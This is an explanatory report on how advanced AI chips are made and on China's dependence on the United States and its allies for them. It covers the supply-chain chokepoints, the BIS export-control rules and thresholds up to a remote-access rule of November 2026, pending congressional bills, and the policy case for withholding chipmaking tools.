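# China's dependence on the United States and its allies for advanced chips

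## How advanced chips are made and who supplies them

China depends on foreign firms for the most advanced computer chips and for most of the machines that make them. Nearly all of those firms are headquartered in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan or the Netherlands (the "supplier countries"). The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it and several allies also restrict sales of the machines. Such restrictions can only work at a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain that so few firms or countries control that they can stop a buyer by refusing to sell.

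A chip is a set of electronic circuits on a small piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. Its working parts are switches called transistors, and an advanced chip has billions of them. Logic chips do calculations, while memory chips store data. An AI chip combines the two, with fast memory right beside a logic part that specialises in the enormous number of simple, parallel calculations AI models need.

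### From design to data centre

The Californian company Nvidia, for example, designs the Blackwell generation of AI chips, which it launched in 2024, but owns no factory to make them. Its engineers write an abstract model of the circuit, and specialised software turns the model into a physical layout. American firms, chiefly Synopsys and Cadence, also dominate the supply of this software. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the design time for a leading AI chip at a year or longer. The designers work from a kit of rules and data that the manufacturer supplies for one process, so they cannot simply take a finished layout to another manufacturer.

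The American companies Google, Amazon and AMD also design AI chips, as does Huawei in China. But Nvidia's chips provided over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends.

The chip's layout then goes to Taiwan to be manufactured. A factory that makes chips on silicon wafers is called a fab, and a firm that runs fabs to make other firms' designs is called a foundry. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the foundry for nearly all the world's AI chips except Huawei's. It took 75% of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 6% for South Korea's Samsung, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*. An executive at Broadcom, which designs Google's AI chips, called TSMC's limited capacity a bottleneck (quoted in Center for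 a New American Security [CNAS], 2026).

The fab starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon usually 300 mm across, and a set of photomasks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer much as a stencil does. ASML's *Strategic report*, from the Dutch maker of lithography machines, sets out how a fab builds up one layer:

1. A machine deposits a thin film of material on the wafer.
2. Another coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical.
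3. A lithography machine projects the pattern of the mask onto the photoresist.
4. Baking and developing fix the pattern.
5. Reactive gases etch away the material that the photoresist leaves bare.
6. Where the silicon needs different electrical properties, a machine bombards it with ions.
7. The fab strips off the remaining photoresist and begins the next layer.

The lower layers form the transistors, and the upper layers form the metal wiring that connects them. Other machines polish, clean and measure the wafer along the way. The whole process takes hundreds of steps and up to six months.

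The finished wafer is cut into small rectangles called dies, and the share of dies that work is the yield. One contaminant in the wrong place can ruin a die, and large dies fail more often because they have more places for it to land. A fab pays for the whole wafer whatever the yield, so a firm can make working chips and still lose money on every one if the yield is low.

AI chips also use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked dies of ordinary working memory (DRAM) connected by wires that run vertically through the silicon. Three firms make almost all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung had 50% and 33% of the market, and the American firm Micron had 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and Epoch AI judges that in late 2025 it was perhaps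 the tightest limit on how many AI chips the world could make.

TSMC then joins logic and memory in one package. A single logic die cannot be much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so Blackwell uses two, side by side, with eight stacks of HBM around them. All of these sit on an interposer, a piece of silicon with dense copper wiring that carries data between the dies. People in the industry use "chip" for both a single die and the whole package, which causes a good deal of confusion in production figures. TSMC calls its version of this packaging CoWoS, and capacity is scarce enough to have its own targets. Zeng (2026) reported a target of 125,000 wafers a month in *Foundry 2.0*, written for the market research firm IDC.

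Contract manufacturers do the final assembly and testing. The *Business* chapter of Nvidia's annual report names Hon Hai and Wistron, both Taiwanese, and Fabrinet, which manufactures mainly in Thailand. The chips then go into data-centre racks. One current model holds 72 chips and gives off about 120 kilowatts of heat, roughly the average electricity use of 120 American homes. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* says the company has at times waited more than 12 months for supplies.

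### What a denser node buys

Each generation of chipmaking technology is called a process node and labelled in nanometres. At 130 nm, the label still gave the width of the smallest feature on the chip. Later, as transistors became harder to shrink sideways, engineers began to build them upwards, while marketing departments kept lowering the number. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) explains that a label such as "3 nm" no longer refers to the size of any part of the chip.

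Transistor density is a better guide. Epoch AI gives a density of 224 million transistors per square millimetre for N3P, the TSMC process used for Nvidia's next generation of chips, and 113 million for the best process that SMIC, China's leading foundry, has in mass production. A die of the maximum size could therefore hold at most about 190 billion transistors on N3P and about 96 billion on SMIC's process.

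More transistors on a die mean more calculations at once and more calculations per watt. *AI Chips*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), emphasizes that smaller transistors switch faster and use less energy. Moving data between chips also takes several orders of magnitude more energy than keeping it on one, so fitting more onto a single chip saves energy.

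For decades the cost of making a chip hardly depended on how many transistors it held, so doubling the number of transistors roughly halved the cost of each. According to Stanford University, the cost per transistor began to level off around 2012. Cost comparisons now need to include running a chip for some years as well as buying it. On that basis, CSET's *Why AI Chips Matter* estimated in 2020 that state-of-the-art chips were at least ten times as cost-effective as old ones over a three-year life, largely because old chips waste so much electricity.

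That figure applies to chips many generations behind. The size of the gap matters because it determines whether a lower purchase price can make up for the extra electricity. A modern AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and draws about 1,000 watts, so running it continuously for three years at ten cents a kilowatt-hour costs around $2,600. If a rival chip needs twice the energy for the same work, the buyer pays another $2,600, which a lower purchase price can easily cover. If it needs ten times the energy, the extra electricity costs almost $24,000, which may outweigh the savings even if the chip is free.

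Better process nodes account for only part of the progress in AI chips. Nvidia's 2022 H100 performed seventeen times as much computation per dollar as its 2016 P100, and Epoch AI attributes such gains to denser transistors, better chip architecture, and less precise arithmetic. Halving the number of digits in a calculation roughly doubles a chip's speed on any node. A designer that has to use an older process can therefore still improve its chips, though it starts each generation with fewer transistors than its competitors.

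### Why so few firms remain

Many companies used to make the most advanced chips. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, a policy brief that CSET published with the Brookings Institution, Khan and Flynn (2020) counted the chipmakers that in 2019 were able or planning to make chips at each node or a smaller one, and grouped them by where they were headquartered.

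| Node (nm) | First mass production | All firms | United States | Taiwan | South Korea | Japan | China | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 1999 | 94 | 24 | 9 | 4 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| 90 | 2003 | 48 | 11 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 16 | 5 |
| 45 | 2007 | 26 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| 22 | 2012 | 16 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 16 | 2014 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2016 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
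| 5 | 2020 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The count includes firms' plans, so the last row overstates how many were producing chips. When the brief appeared, only TSMC and Samsung were making 5 nm chips; Intel, the third firm, still hoped to. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) names the same three companies as the competitors at 2 nm.

High costs explain much of the shake-out among chipmakers. By 2020 a state-of-the-art fab cost more than $10 billion. Chipmaking tools account for as much as 80% of that, according to data from the industry association SEMI, though the American Semiconductor Industry Association puts their share of a fab's capital spending at 57%. Only a firm with enough orders to keep these machines busy can earn back the investment before the next generation of chipmaking technology arrives. In mid-2019 TSMC was investing $34 billion in new fabs, nearly twice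 the $18.8 billion that China's national chip fund had allocated by 2018.

The split between design and manufacture also concentrated production in foundries. Firms like Nvidia gave up fabs, or never had them, because they expected design to earn higher margins. They ordered their chips from foundries, which could serve dozens of designers and so fill a fab that no single designer could fill alone. As this happened, the US share of the world's chip manufacturing fell from 37% in 1990 to 12% in 2021.

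Money alone is not enough to compete at the frontier. CSET lists clusters of know-how, along with rising costs and economies of scale, as a reason so few firms can operate profitably there. Much of this know-how concerns yield, and engineers acquire it by running wafers, finding out what went wrong and adjusting the process, so the firm with the most orders gets the most practice. Samsung had a 2 nm chip on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did, but its share of foundry revenue slipped to 6.4% by the third quarter, and Counterpoint Research still regards better 2 nm yield as the key to winning orders. Samsung has the tools, the capital and decades of experience, while a newcomer would have less of each and a wider gap to close.

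### The tools, and what comes after the sale

A fab needs dozens of types of tool, and firms from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan together hold over 90% of the market by CSET's estimate. Lithography is the most concentrated part of it. The smallest feature that a lithography machine can print, its critical dimension (CD), follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

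Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) describes how well the optics gather and focus it, and k₁ accounts for everything else in the process. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nm or longer. The best DUV machines are immersion machines, which keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer to raise NA to 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm, and the standard model has an NA of 0.33. At the same k₁, EUV prints features about three and a half times finer than immersion DUV. A fab without EUV has to expose a dense layer several times through different masks.

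ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. Khan and Flynn found that only ASML and Nikon of Japan sell DUV machines that can produce chips at 90 nm and below in volume. An advanced fab needs both kinds of machine, because EUV prints only the most intricate layers and DUV prints most of the rest. ASML's own supply chain also has chokepoints. The company buys from some 5,100 suppliers, but it develops the optics for its newest EUV machines with just one partner, Carl Zeiss SMT of Germany.

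Besides lithography tools, the main classes of chipmaking equipment are deposition tools, which lay down films, etching tools, which cut the pattern into them, and inspection and metrology tools, which look for defects and check that each layer lines up with the one below. The big American suppliers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and the big Japanese one is Tokyo Electron. ASML also sells inspection tools. An embargo on these tools would need more governments to agree than one on lithography, because more countries supply them. Khan and Flynn list South Korea among the sources of some etching and polishing equipment, and Taiwan among the sources of ion implanters.

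Fabs still depend on their suppliers after buying the machines. Of ASML's €32.7 billion in sales in 2025, €8.2 billion, or a quarter, came from servicing and upgrading machines that customers already had. Fabs also depend on suppliers' software. ASML says its machines could not print the features of advanced chips without its control software, which uses measurements from inspection tools to correct each exposure.

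Spare parts and repair skills are harder to judge. About 95% of the machines that ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still running, but with ASML's help, so the figure doesn't show how long a Chinese fab could keep its existing machines running without it. Even ASML, which built the model, has had to redesign obsolete electronics, recover lost documentation and reverse-engineer parts to keep one machine from the early 1990s going until 2035.

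In 2018, the United States imposed export controls on Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory maker that was bringing a new $6 billion fab into operation. American and Dutch toolmakers immediately withdrew their support staff, and Jinhua halted production. The case is strong evidence that a new fab cannot start without its suppliers' support, but weaker evidence about a fab that has run for years with experienced engineers. For established fabs, Khan and Flynn rely on an acknowledged assumption that Chinese firms could not keep the machines in good repair over the long term.

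China has its own companies at most of these steps. SMIC is its leading foundry and the third largest in the world by revenue. Huawei, best known for telecoms equipment and phones, designs the Ascend series, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips. CXMT, the country's largest DRAM maker, is expanding into HBM. YMTC makes flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. Naura, a toolmaker in Beijing, sells etching and deposition machines. SiCarrier, a younger toolmaker in Shenzhen with close ties to Huawei, is developing a wide range of tools to replace foreign ones.

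## What the export controls forbid

The United States restricts chip exports under the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. BIS usually requires sellers to apply for a licence rather than banning sales outright, and it publishes the policy by which it will judge applications. It refuses almost all applications under a presumption of denial, and weighs each one on its merits under case-by-case review. BIS can therefore allow more sales by changing the policy, without removing anything from the list of restricted goods, as it did for Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026.

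### Licences, lists and foreign-made goods

Whether a product needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Every controlled product has a classification number, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 3B001 for lithography machines. The strictest rules on AI chips apply to Macau and to "Country Group D:5", a list of countries under American arms embargoes that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

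The Entity List restricts particular buyers. A typical entry, such as those in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Expanded to More Chinese, Russian, Other Entities*, requires a licence for everything the regulations cover, including ordinary parts, and sets a presumption of denial with a few exceptions. BIS added Huawei in May 2019 and SMIC in December 2020. SMIC's entry was milder because the presumption of denial applied only to items needed solely to make chips at 10 nm and below, and BIS reviewed other applications case by case.

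A listed company can try to buy through a subsidiary that is not on the list. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed ones. Weeks later, the United States and China agreed a trade truce, and BIS suspended the ownership rule until 9 November 2026 and may prolong the suspension (BIS, 2025).

Controls on goods leaving the United States would miss most of the chip trade, since TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends American export controls to a product made abroad if the maker used certain American technology or software, or if a major part of the factory is a product of that technology. Nearly every advanced fab has American tools, so nearly every advanced chip meets one of these conditions. TSMC then needs an American licence to send a restricted chip from Taiwan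 to China.

BIS has written several versions of this rule, each for a particular set of products and buyers. It used one against Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped supplying the company that September. Another applies to companies whose Entity List entry carries a "footnote 4". After BIS gave that label to two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries in October 2023, foreign foundries needed a licence to ship them chips, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains.

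Two further provisions extend American control abroad. The *de minimis* rule covers foreign products that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts, usually 25% by value for China. Restrictions on "US persons" require American citizens, permanent residents and companies to have a licence to help with advanced chip production in China, wherever the equipment comes from.

The Netherlands and Japan have their own control lists, and neither country has an equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. Both lists describe machines by their technical properties and do not name China. Since 23 July 2023, Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking tool, including equipment for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography, with easier terms for 42 friendly countries and regions.

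The Dutch list has grown in stages. Since September 2023, ASML has needed a Dutch licence to export its more advanced immersion DUV machines, which the list defines partly by overlay, or how accurately a machine lines up one chip layer with another. The Dutch threshold was 1.5 nm. In October 2023, the United States set its own threshold at 2.4 nm for machines going to advanced Chinese fabs, which extended US controls to two older ASML models. The Dutch government took over licensing those two models in September 2024 and added some measuring and inspection equipment to its list in April 2025.

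### How BIS classifies a chip

BIS scores AI chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. On 16-bit numbers it runs at half the speed, which gives the same score. Nvidia also advertises double these speeds for calculations that skip zeros in a regular pattern, but BIS doesn't count the higher speeds.

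The main performance threshold is 4,800, and the H100 scores more than three times that. The original rule of October 2022 restricted a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 that calculated just as fast but had slower links to other chips.

In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed test and added one for performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres. Without this second test, a designer could have sold several small, modern chips that each scored below 4,800 and left the customer to combine them. A chip now falls into the most restricted class if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 and has a density of at least 5.92. A lower class covers two further groups:

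- chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

The next table applies both rules to five Nvidia chips, using the published or widely reported specifications.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | Link speed (GB/s) | TPP | Performance density | Licence for China, October 2022 rule | Licence for China, October 2023 rule |
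|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 624 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 1,979 | 900 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 1,979 | 400 | 15,832 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 296 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia built the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. Its TPP is 32 points below the first threshold for the lower class, and its density is just below the 3.2 that would put it in the second group. It uses the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100 with much of the computing circuitry switched off, which lowers both its TPP and its density.

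Neither test counts memory speed. The H20 can read about 4,000 gigabytes a second from its memory, compared with 3,350 for the H100. A language model has to read its parameters from memory repeatedly as it writes an answer, and memory speed often limits it more than arithmetic speed does. The H20 was therefore a weak chip for training models but a fairly good one for running them.

### From the EUV refusal to the HBM controls

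The first important restriction came in mid-2019, when the Dutch government did not renew ASML's licence to ship one EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. The government had granted the licence in 2018, and American officials then lobbied against the sale. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

On 7 October 2022, the United States moved from restricting particular companies to restricting China as a whole. BIS introduced the chip threshold of 4,800 and a version of the foreign direct product rule to go with it. It also required licences for some advanced chipmaking tools, and for any item under the regulations that the exporter knew would go to a Chinese fab making:

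- logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, or with the three-dimensional transistors typical of those nodes
- DRAM at 18 nm or below
- flash memory with 128 or more layers

The end-use control depends on what a fab makes. A Chinese fab that makes 28 nm chips can still buy a tool that an advanced fab can't, unless the tool itself is restricted. The October 2022 rules also restricted US persons, so American engineers could no longer service equipment in the advanced fabs without a licence.

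BIS revised the rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. The revision changed the chip tests and required licences for exports to dozens more countries through which chips might reach China. It also required licences for exports to companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country, wherever their offices were, so a Chinese firm could no longer avoid the requirement by having its chips delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore.

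The next large revision, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls*, appeared in December 2024 with 140 additions to the Entity List. BIS added 24 types of chipmaking tool and three types of software to its controls. It also applied the foreign direct product rule to more foreign-made tools, but exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan and some other countries. The United States still relied on those governments to set and enforce their own controls on the most important machines.

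The same revision restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Exports need a licence if a stack can move more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. Every type of HBM in production at the time exceeded that limit, and a stack of HBM3, the generation in the H100, reaches around 7. The foreign direct product rule extends the control to SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. The control does not cover HBM that a manufacturer has already packaged with a logic die, so Chinese buyers could still get the memory inside chips such as the H20.

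### Foundry checks and an abandoned worldwide system

In its last month, January 2025, the Biden administration issued two more rules. The first, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), addressed the problem that a foundry may not know what a customer's chip is for. Foundries and packaging firms must now presume that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nm and below is a restricted AI chip. A later notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) describes three ways to overcome the presumption, which depend on an approved designer, an approved packaging company, or a designer that meets certain criteria for authorisation. For example, a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors can pass if an approved company packages it and vouches for the count.

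The second, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have set up a worldwide licensing system. It sorted countries into three tiers and gave each middle-tier country a quota of 790 million TPP, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates to roughly 50,000 high-end chips. It also put controls on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some AI models. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

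The repeal left it unclear which license requirement applied. The Diffusion Rule had replaced the 2023 requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies with a worldwide one that BIS was not enforcing, so some exporters could argue that neither applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that the 2023 requirement was still in force (Wise, 2026, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*). Quartz (2026) reported that the question was whether Chinese AI companies had been able to get high-end chips through their operations in countries like Malaysia.

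### The reversals on the H20 and H200

BIS can also restrict a product by writing to its maker, without publishing a rule. On 9 April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory speed or link speed. TPP leaves out both of these speeds. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell.

In July, Nvidia announced the government had promised to grant licences after all. In August, President Trump said the company would hand over 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Some customers' licences came through that month, but the government had not published a regulation establishing the payment. The thresholds in the published rules did not change throughout this period.

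The administration did publish a rule for the H200, a stronger chip. The H200 has the same logic die and TPP (15,832) as the H100, but more and faster memory. Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it if the US government received 25% of the revenue. BIS carried out the change on 15 January 2026 in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

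The H200 still needs a licence. What changed is the review policy, which went from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X also fits, with a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not, since a B200 scores about 36,000. The notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, sets several conditions, which the law firm Pillsbury describes in more detail:

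- The chip must already be on sale in the United States.
- The exporter must certify that American buyers have enough supply and that production for China will not take foundry capacity from them.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau must not exceed 50% of the amount shipped for use in the United States.
- The Chinese customer must have adequate physical security and must screen its own users to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.
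- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each batch to check its performance.

The testing condition also allows the United States to collect the payment as an import tariff. Most of these chips come from Taiwan and must enter the United States for testing before they can go to China, so they incur a 25% tariff on entry. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* concludes that the easier review policy appears to be tied to chips that have paid this tariff. The arrangement avoids a direct tax on exports, which the US Constitution forbids.

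### The rule of 16 November 2026

Until late 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent remote access to advanced chips that they could not buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to an opinion that BIS gave in January 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014. The agency held that providing computing power over a network was not an export, because no hardware or software was transferred.

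On 16 November 2026, BIS filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. It is an "interim final rule", so it applies while the agency takes public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. The text refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", as a recent executive order requires. According to the agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule.

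The first main change is that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use advanced chips to provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, another D:5 country or Macau. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS will review applications case by case.

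Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of more than 12 million. That is the combined TPP of about 758 H100s, or of about 300 of the Blackwell chips in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, which would fill just over four racks. The rule adds together the TPP of data centres that share resources over a network, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting work between them.

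The requirement also applies when a data centre changes its business after buying the chips. An operator that already rents this much computing to Chinese companies has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or posts on a social network.

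The second change requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whoever the end customer is, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass chips on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

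The two changes overlap, as some invented cases show:

| Shipment | Before 19 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips to a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia | Licence | Licence |
| Chips to a Malaysian-owned data centre with only local customers | No licence | Licence |
| Chips to an American-owned data centre in Malaysia with no Chinese customers | No licence | No licence, but the exporter must report |
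| Chips to a Norwegian data centre that will rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer | No licence | Licence |
| Chips to a Norwegian data centre that will rent 500 H100s to the same developer | No licence | No licence |

The "before" column for the Norwegian cases is based on BIS's earlier published position. The new rule includes statements about whether past rentals were legal. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable" and advises data-centre operators to consider their risk of enforcement.

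BIS also narrowed the ways foundries and packaging firms can overcome the presumption that a chip is restricted. Their options now depend on where the chip's designer is located or has its ultimate headquarters, which affects companies that would otherwise design an AI chip in one country and order it from a foundry in another. The rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. China's foreign ministry condemned the new restrictions the next day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

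### The three bills in the 2027 defence bill

BIS can withdraw its own rules, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule after four months, but an act of Congress is harder to undo. Supporters of tighter controls have therefore tried to attach three chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. The Senate's July 2026 version included all three, as Rocco reported in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

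On 8 December 2026, the House and Senate released separate drafts of the defence bill with identical wording on chip exports, according to *Jetten says Europe must decide 'our own economic future' on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026). The House draft is the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The shared wording differs from what the sponsors first proposed.

**The MATCH Act**, in its December text, would give allied governments 150 days to match American controls on advanced chipmaking equipment. If they didn't, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' tools. This would end the arrangement of December 2024, under which Dutch and Japanese toolmakers mainly follow their own governments' rules. Suppliers would also need a licence to service equipment in Chinese fabs. Foreign-owned fabs in China, such as Samsung's in Xi'an and TSMC's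 in Nanjing, would be exempt, and the provisions would expire after five years.

Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, said negotiators had softened the original MATCH Act (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). He thinks the softened version would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy today.

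The AI Overwatch Act has changed since its sponsors introduced it in the House in December 2025, after Trump's announcement on the H200. The original version would have given Congress the final say over exports of high-performance AI chips to adversary countries, according to Tom's Hardware (*Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*). Its supporters wanted to stop sales of the H200 and MI325X. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, compares the proposed oversight to that for arms sales, where the administration must notify Congress of a large sale and Congress can vote to block it.

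The proposal began as an attempt to block the H200, but by July 2026 the Senate version had a narrower target. It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips for 18 months, down from two years in an earlier draft, according to a report posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). Banks's office also said the bill would write into law the existing controls in the H200 rule, under which Nvidia could sell that chip.

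According to Stan, the December text would require Commerce to deny every application to sell top-end AI chips to firms in China or other countries of concern. McGuire again says the Blackwell ban would last 18 months. If it began at the end of 2026, it would run until mid-2028, about four years after Nvidia launched the first Blackwell chips. McGuire adds that the bill would require Commerce to license remote access to AI chips, which would give the November rule a basis in statute.

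**The Chip Security Act** is meant to curb smuggling. The version introduced in May 2025 would have required exporters to build location verification into advanced chips, or the products that contain them, within six months of enactment. The negotiated version gives the Commerce Department a year to start requiring proof that buyers abroad have not diverted their chips. Audits would count as well as location checks, so a company could in principle comply without changing its chips.

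None of the three was law on 9 December 2026, when Stan reported that Congress could vote on the defence bill as soon as that week. The Dutch trade minister travelled to Washington the same day to lobby against the MATCH Act.

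## The case for withholding chipmaking tools, and for withholding chips as well

The supplier countries could use these chokepoints in two ways. Both involve refusing to sell China the machines that make advanced chips, but they differ on whether to sell it the chips themselves. Khan and Flynn argued in April 2020 that China should be able to keep buying advanced chips for peaceful commercial use. Since October 2022, the United States has withheld the most advanced AI chips as well, though it has licensed some sales since 2025.

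### Sell the chips but not the tools

In 2020, China could buy most of the chipmaking tools and chips it wanted. According to CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, the American control list at the time covered some lithography and deposition tools but not etching tools or graphics processors (the chips most AI developers use), and officials approved most licence applications. By late 2018, China was the second-largest importer of American chipmaking tools, ahead of Taiwan, even though Taiwan had more fab capacity. Subsidies may explain this. SMIC received state support equal to over 40% of its revenue between 2014 and 2018, compared with about 1% to 3% for Intel, TSMC and Samsung.

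Khan and Flynn worried that these purchases would let a subsidised Chinese firm run a frontier fab and push out an American, Taiwanese or South Korean competitor, because so few firms can run one at a profit. The Chinese government could then get chips for weapons and surveillance without foreign approval, and the supplier countries would lose a means of influencing its conduct on human rights and regional security.

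Tools offered a way to prevent this, because three countries sell over 90% of them. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, put the American share at 47%, Japan's at 30% and the Netherlands' at 17%. Chinese firms made about 2% of the world's tools, and Khan and Flynn considered those too outdated for a state-of-the-art fab. They gave four reasons why China would struggle to do better:

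- Central planners allocate resources badly.
- China lacks engineers with the right experience.
- The machines are extremely complex.
- The leading toolmakers have a long head start.

China had also spent little on the problem. As of 2017, its national chip fund had put about 65% of its money into fabs and 8% into tools and materials.

The last premise concerns the toolmakers, which stood to lose a large customer. Khan and Flynn assumed that global demand for chips would be the same wherever they were made. If Chinese fabs couldn't expand, fabs elsewhere would, and they would buy the tools that China would have bought. ASML's chief executive made a similar point in January 2020, saying that if the company could not ship to "customer A or country B", it would ship to customer C and country D.

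ASML still planned on this basis four years later. *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen 2025) quotes ASML's finance chief telling analysts that the company models its sales on global wafer demand, with no "specific China element". Gregory Allen, an adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, supports withholding chips as well as tools, so both camps rely on this premise.

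This argument probably holds better over ten years than over two. A fab that exists only because of government subsidies adds to the demand for tools, and if it can't buy them, foreign fabs need not buy them instead. Khan and Flynn accepted that toolmakers might lose these subsidised sales in the near term, and suggested that the United States and its allies fund joint research to compensate.

### The 45 nm line

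The main proposal was a presumption of denial for lithography machines able to make chips at 45 nm or smaller. The supplier countries already required export licences for such machines but usually granted them. These countries would also apply stricter controls to the other chipmaking tools whose supply they dominate.

Khan and Flynn chose the 45 nm node, which was already old in 2020, because an immersion DUV machine that prints 45 nm chips can also print 7 nm chips with repeated exposures. A government that allows the machine for making 45 nm chips therefore also makes 7 nm production possible. They wanted stricter controls on tools than the United States imposed in October 2022, when it treated fabs making older chips more leniently.

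They projected how China's share of world capacity would change, counting first by wafers and then by transistors. The transistor count gives more weight to advanced fabs. They also calculated the effect of a milder version that would spare foreign-owned fabs in China, such as those of TSMC and Samsung.

| Fabs | Measure | Share before controls | Share after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned | Wafers | 15.2% | 10.6% |
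| Chinese-owned | Transistors (quality-adjusted) | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| All fabs in China, sparing foreign-owned ones | Wafers | 22.6% | 18.0% |
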